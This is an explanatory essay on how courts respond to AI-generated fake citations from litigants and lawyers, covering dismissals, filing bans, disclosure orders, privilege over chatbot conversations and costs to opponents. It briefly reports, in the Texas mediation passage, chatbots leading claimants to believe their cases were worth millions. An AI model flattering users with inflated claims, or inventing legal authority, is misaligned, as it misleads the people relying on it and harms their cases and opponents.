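Judges can harm a litigant more by ending a case than by imposing a fine. AJC (2025), the website of Atlanta's main newspaper, reports that Georgia judges have both dismissed cases and imposed fines over AI-generated citations. Kotchka lost the right to have his appeal decided. Flores, a New York litigant, said he had used the chatbot Grok only for research and had written his papers himself. According to *AI v. Nicki Minaj*, his lawsuit failed because of the resulting errors, and he complained that the judge "wasn't looking at the case on its merits".

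Even a missing form can lead to a penalty. Mealey's *Pro Se Plaintiffs' Failure To Comply With AI Certifications Nets Different Results* (2025) describes two federal rulings, one from Georgia and one from North Carolina, on plaintiffs without lawyers who had left out a required certificate about AI. One court struck the plaintiff's motion for summary judgment (a request to win without a trial) and also questioned some of the citations. The other refused to strike anything, reasoning that the certificate exists to protect the court, not for opponents to use against a plaintiff.

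Losing a case can cost far more than a fine. Lynn White, the Long Beach tenant who won her appeal with the help of ChatGPT, avoided roughly $55,000 in penalties and more than $18,000 in overdue rent, according to NBC News' *These people ditched lawyers for ChatGPT in court*. If her brief had contained one invented case and the judges had thrown out her whole argument because of it, she would have lost about $73,000 and her home. Julien's judges, by contrast, still considered his appeal.

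The same is true of smaller claims. Someone with an even chance of winning $5,200, which is more than most state court judgments, has a claim worth about $2,600. Losing the right to a hearing costs that person five times what Brownfield paid. The loss depends on how strong the case was, not on how careless the filer was. The opponent gains what the filer loses, perhaps after spending only an hour or two looking for the fake citation. Dismissal is therefore a poor penalty for a first mistake, though it is easier to defend when a person keeps citing invented law after several warnings.

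Courts can also restrict what a person files in future. Donald Sauve, a 69-year-old from Minnesota, sued his ex-wife, her divorce lawyer and the state judge who had ruled against him. Goren reports that a federal court dismissed his handwritten complaint within a month because it had no power to hear the case. Three months later he returned with a typed version and fifty more documents, which ChatGPT and Claude had helped him prepare. Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed that too and ordered that any further filings would be "shredded without any additional notice", according to TechSpot. The order spares the people Sauve was suing from having to respond again. It would do him real harm only if it blocked a sound argument he wanted to make later.

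A judge in Maine chose a much milder response in *Prescott v. Beall* (2025). Timothy Beall, a defendant without a lawyer, admitted that AI had given him false citations and promised not to repeat the mistake. He must now state in every filing that he has checked his citations and that they support his points. Beall can still defend himself, and the condition requires little of him except time.

### Which lawyers file invented cases

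Lawyers who face these penalties disproportionately work alone or in small firms. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (October 2025) examined 114 American cases from Charlotin's database in which lawyers had filed papers with AI errors. The cases involved 129 firms and government offices. Half were lawyers working alone, another 39.5% were firms with 25 lawyers or fewer, and only two were firms with more than a thousand. The errors came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of the cases and from the defendant's side in 31%.

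Individuals who sue companies mostly hire small firms, if they can hire anyone. So when an individual and a large company are in dispute, the individual's side is more likely to face a penalty over AI, with or without a lawyer. This gives some support to the charge about inequality. But Pfefferkorn did not compare her figures with the number of papers that small firms file. America has many small firms, and they might make up most of the list even if they were no more careless than large ones. Large firms can also pay junior staff to check every citation before a judge sees it.

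After an AI error at Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, the legal ethics scholar Bradley Wendel worried that judges might wonder how they could punish a busy lawyer working alone, or someone with no lawyer at all. In Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use*, he called for a "really determined effort to hold the line".

### Orders that apply only to people without lawyers

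Some courts have gone beyond equal treatment and put extra duties on laypeople. Marc Treadwell, a federal judge in Georgia, has ordered self-represented plaintiffs to disclose any use of AI and to vouch for the accuracy of their papers, Goren reports. In Texas, the state employment agency no longer lets people without lawyers use AI during mediation, according to practitioners cited in *Hey Claude* (2026), an article by FordHarrison, a law firm that defends employers. The agency apparently acted after chatbots led claimants to believe their cases were worth millions.

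In 2023, the federal court for eastern Missouri barred self-represented people, but not lawyers, from drafting papers with generative AI. At the time, Bloomberg Law's *Missouri AI Rules Could Impede Access to Justice* found no other rule like it among at least 22 court rules on the use of AI. Husch Blackwell's *Navigating the New Frontier* reports that the court now holds both groups to the same standard and, apart from one judge's own requirement, does not make anyone file a certificate. A September 2024 notice from the court, which Ropes & Gray summarises, reminds both groups that they are responsible for whatever they file.

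Lawyers account for nearly 40% of the American entries in Charlotin's database, so an order that covers only laypeople ignores a large part of the problem, even though laypeople account for most of the entries. Such an order also makes Ana disclose that she used a chatbot, while the landlord's lawyer, who may have used the same one, does not have to. Where the court named the lawyer's tool, Pfefferkorn found that it was ChatGPT about half the time.

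Restrictions on AI can also fall more heavily on poor litigants. In 2025 a federal judge in Arizona let a man sue without prepaying the filing fee but barred him from using AI to redraft his complaint, according to Mealey's *Judge: Pro Se Plaintiff May Not Use AI In Drafting Amended Complaint* (2025). His first version, apparently written by ChatGPT, listed statutes and other authority but alleged no facts, so the judge had a sensible reason for wanting the man's own account. But federal judges routinely screen the complaints of people who ask for a fee waiver. A plaintiff who could pay the $405 fee might have filed the same document and heard nothing about AI until the defendant objected.

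A ban on AI that applies to everyone can still burden unrepresented people more than lawyers. Judge Christopher Boyko of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio forbids both lawyers and unrepresented parties to use AI in preparing any filing, but exempts information from search engines, including Westlaw, LexisNexis and Google. Lawyers lose a convenience but keep their research databases, while laypeople can still search Google but may lose their only help in turning the results into a draft.

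### Whether conversations with a chatbot stay private

Ana asked a chatbot whether it mattered that she had complained about the boiler only by phone, and her landlord's lawyer may demand a copy of the conversation. If she had asked a lawyer, attorney-client privilege would have kept the conversation from her landlord. Schwanda Rountree, a lawyer who represents workers, told Bloomberg Government that such records can damage a plaintiff whose first account of events differs from the one in the court papers.

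On the same day in February 2026, two federal courts ruled on whether people can withhold their exchanges with AI from the other side in a case. In Michigan, a judge protected the ChatGPT conversations of a woman suing for employment discrimination without a lawyer. The judge treated them as work product, meaning material prepared for a lawsuit, which can usually be withheld. In New York, a judge refused to protect documents that a man accused of securities fraud had generated with Claude, because Claude is not a lawyer and the man's own lawyers had not told him to use it. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* adds that the man had no "reasonable expectation of confidentiality", since AI companies can disclose users' data to others.

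These rulings conflict less than they seem to. The woman in Michigan was acting as her own lawyer when she prepared her case, while the man in New York had lawyers but was working without their direction. On that reading, people without lawyers are in the stronger position.

A Colorado ruling in March supports this reading, with conditions. Maritza Braswell, the magistrate judge who finds AI-assisted papers easier to follow, held that Archie Morgan did not have to give a defence contractor the AI-generated drafts in his discrimination suit. According to Goren, she reasoned that information keeps some privacy even when it is sent through another company's system. But Morgan must reveal which tool he used, and he may not put confidential information into the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A large company's law firm can pay for a business version with stronger privacy terms,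 but someone who relies on a free chatbot will have to leave the confidential material out or read it without AI help.

Other judges may disagree with all three rulings, so Ana could not know in advance whether her conversation would be protected. William Garfinkel, a federal magistrate judge in Connecticut, thinks there is a good argument for some kind of protection. Without it, she would risk exposure by asking the candid questions that get the most useful answers.

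### What opponents pay

Companies have the best-documented complaints. Kristin White, who defends employers at the law firm Fisher Phillips, told Bloomberg Government that a suit by an unrepresented plaintiff using AI costs about 10% to 15% more to defend than a typical employment claim. These plaintiffs demand larger settlements, file more motions and fight harder over evidence. On a $50,000 defence, the extra cost would be $5,000 to $7,500, more than most of the fines in the table. Minh Vu, who defends businesses against disability claims at Seyfarth Shaw, said her team sometimes got replies to its filings within an hour.

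FordHarrison gives the same range of 10% to 15% and may be repeating White's estimate. It also describes one plaintiff who filed 29 motions and sent the employer 236 written questions, 144 requests to admit facts and 38 requests for documents. Employment suits by plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 2,052 in 2021 to 4,388 in 2025.

Mortgage companies report something similar. Spencer Lee's *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (2026) describes a wave of suits by people without lawyers that contain fabricated citations and long-discredited arguments. Joseph Briggett's *AI-Fueled Pro Se Suits Pose Rising Risk For Lenders* uses a Mississippi case, *Harris v. Pinnacle Bank*, to show how AI-assisted court filings can prolong a bank's attempt to enforce a loan. Borrowers may welcome that delay, since it can give them more months in the house.

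These accounts come from lawyers who sell their services to the companies concerned, and they rest on few cases. Vu's team, for instance, had handled at least four. The law firm Akerman concedes that comprehensive data do not yet exist. But it makes a fair point that even hopeless claims raise costs, because a defendant has to answer every filing to protect its legal position. The growth in docket entries is consistent with this.

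Most of this expense comes from the number of filings, not from invented cases. Even if a judge fined every plaintiff for every fake citation, the employer would still have to answer 236 questions. Limiting the number of motions and requests would help companies more, without penalising anyone for trusting a chatbot.

Opponents can also struggle to collect what a judge awards them. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer in October 2026 to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed his false AI citations. The judge noted that he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect directly. It would be even harder to collect from a layperson with few assets and no licence to lose. Zheng has appealed against the award against him with a 456-page opening brief, mostly copied from earlier motions.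 The judge had already criticised at least two of those motions for fake citations, and Verisign will presumably have to pay lawyers to answer them again.

A large company can spread these costs across its customers, but many people can't. Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) describes an international custody dispute between Amr Abouelmagd and his ex-wife that went from a federal court in Brooklyn to the Supreme Court. Neither had a lawyer, and he wrote many of his court papers with ChatGPT's help. In December 2025, Justice Sonia Sotomayor denied an emergency request in the case, which was a win for him.

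Nothing suggests that Abouelmagd cited invented law. If he had, his ex-wife would have had to discover it herself, without Westlaw or legal training, in a case about her child. An award of legal fees would have given her nothing because she had no legal fees. A court would help opponents like her more by catching fake citations before they had to answer them, or by awarding them a fixed sum for their time.

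Other litigants might have to wait longer for their cases to be resolved. Bloomberg Government reported in December 2025 that American federal courts already had too few judges and a backlog of cases before they had to start checking filings for invented law. Schiltz has called the surge in AI-assisted suits "an existential threat to the federal courts", according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*. So far, though, Shah and Levy have found no visible slowdown in unrepresented cases, and nobody seems to have measured whether other cases now take longer.

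### Two ideas of equality

People on both sides appeal to equality but mean different things by it. Some mean that the same rule should apply to everyone who files a court paper. Product Law Perspective, a blog that takes the defendant's side, argues for identical standards and consequences, and calls anything less "a subsidy for AI-enabled abuse". Verisign did pay something like a subsidy when the judge halved the award Zheng owed it.

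Others think equality means giving each side a similar chance to have a judge consider its case. David Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, told Law360 that many defendants without lawyers face banks and other institutions. If everyone must verify citations, the bank's lawyer can do it in a few clicks, but Ana may lose a day's wages. Some people also don't know that they need to check. Nicole Silverberg, a tenant in Las Vegas who cited nonexistent cases against her former landlord, told Reuters, "I didn't know AI could be wrong at first."

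Whether leniency is fairer than penalties depends partly on who is on the other side. In a state debt or eviction case, a company with a lawyer typically sues an individual without one, so leniency costs the stronger party a modest sum and may save the weaker one's home. In family court, the opponent may be as poor and untrained as the filer, so excusing one parent moves the burden to the other. Most unrepresented people in federal court are plaintiffs, and the people they sue did not choose to be there. An exemption for everyone without a lawyer would cover all these cases, but the argument for it is strong only in some.

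The argument about a real chance to be heard would also be stronger if more of the penalties were for misunderstanding real cases and fewer were for citing invented ones.

It would also help to know who gets penalised. If most of those who pay or lose their cases had ignored earlier warnings, as Zheng did, equal penalties would do little to entrench inequality, because people could avoid them by heeding the warnings. If many were first-time filers with sound claims, the harm would be serious even if the fines were small. Charlotin's remark suggests they are mostly persistent filers, but he was describing people who had to pay, not those who lost an appeal or a defence without being fined.

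Nobody knows how many people stay out of court because they fear a penalty, since court records don't show who decided not to sue. *Do We Really Need GenAI Standing Orders* (2023) warned that judges' orders about AI might discourage legitimate use by people without lawyers, but it did not measure this. The rising number of lawsuits doesn't show that few people are deterred, since many more might have filed without the threat of a penalty.

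Eviction cases are an exception, because the court has the name of every tenant a landlord sues, including those who never answer. Researchers could compare how many tenants default before and after a county's judges start publicising fines for fake citations. If defaults rose there and not in neighbouring counties, some tenants in Ana's position probably decided it was safer to file nothing.
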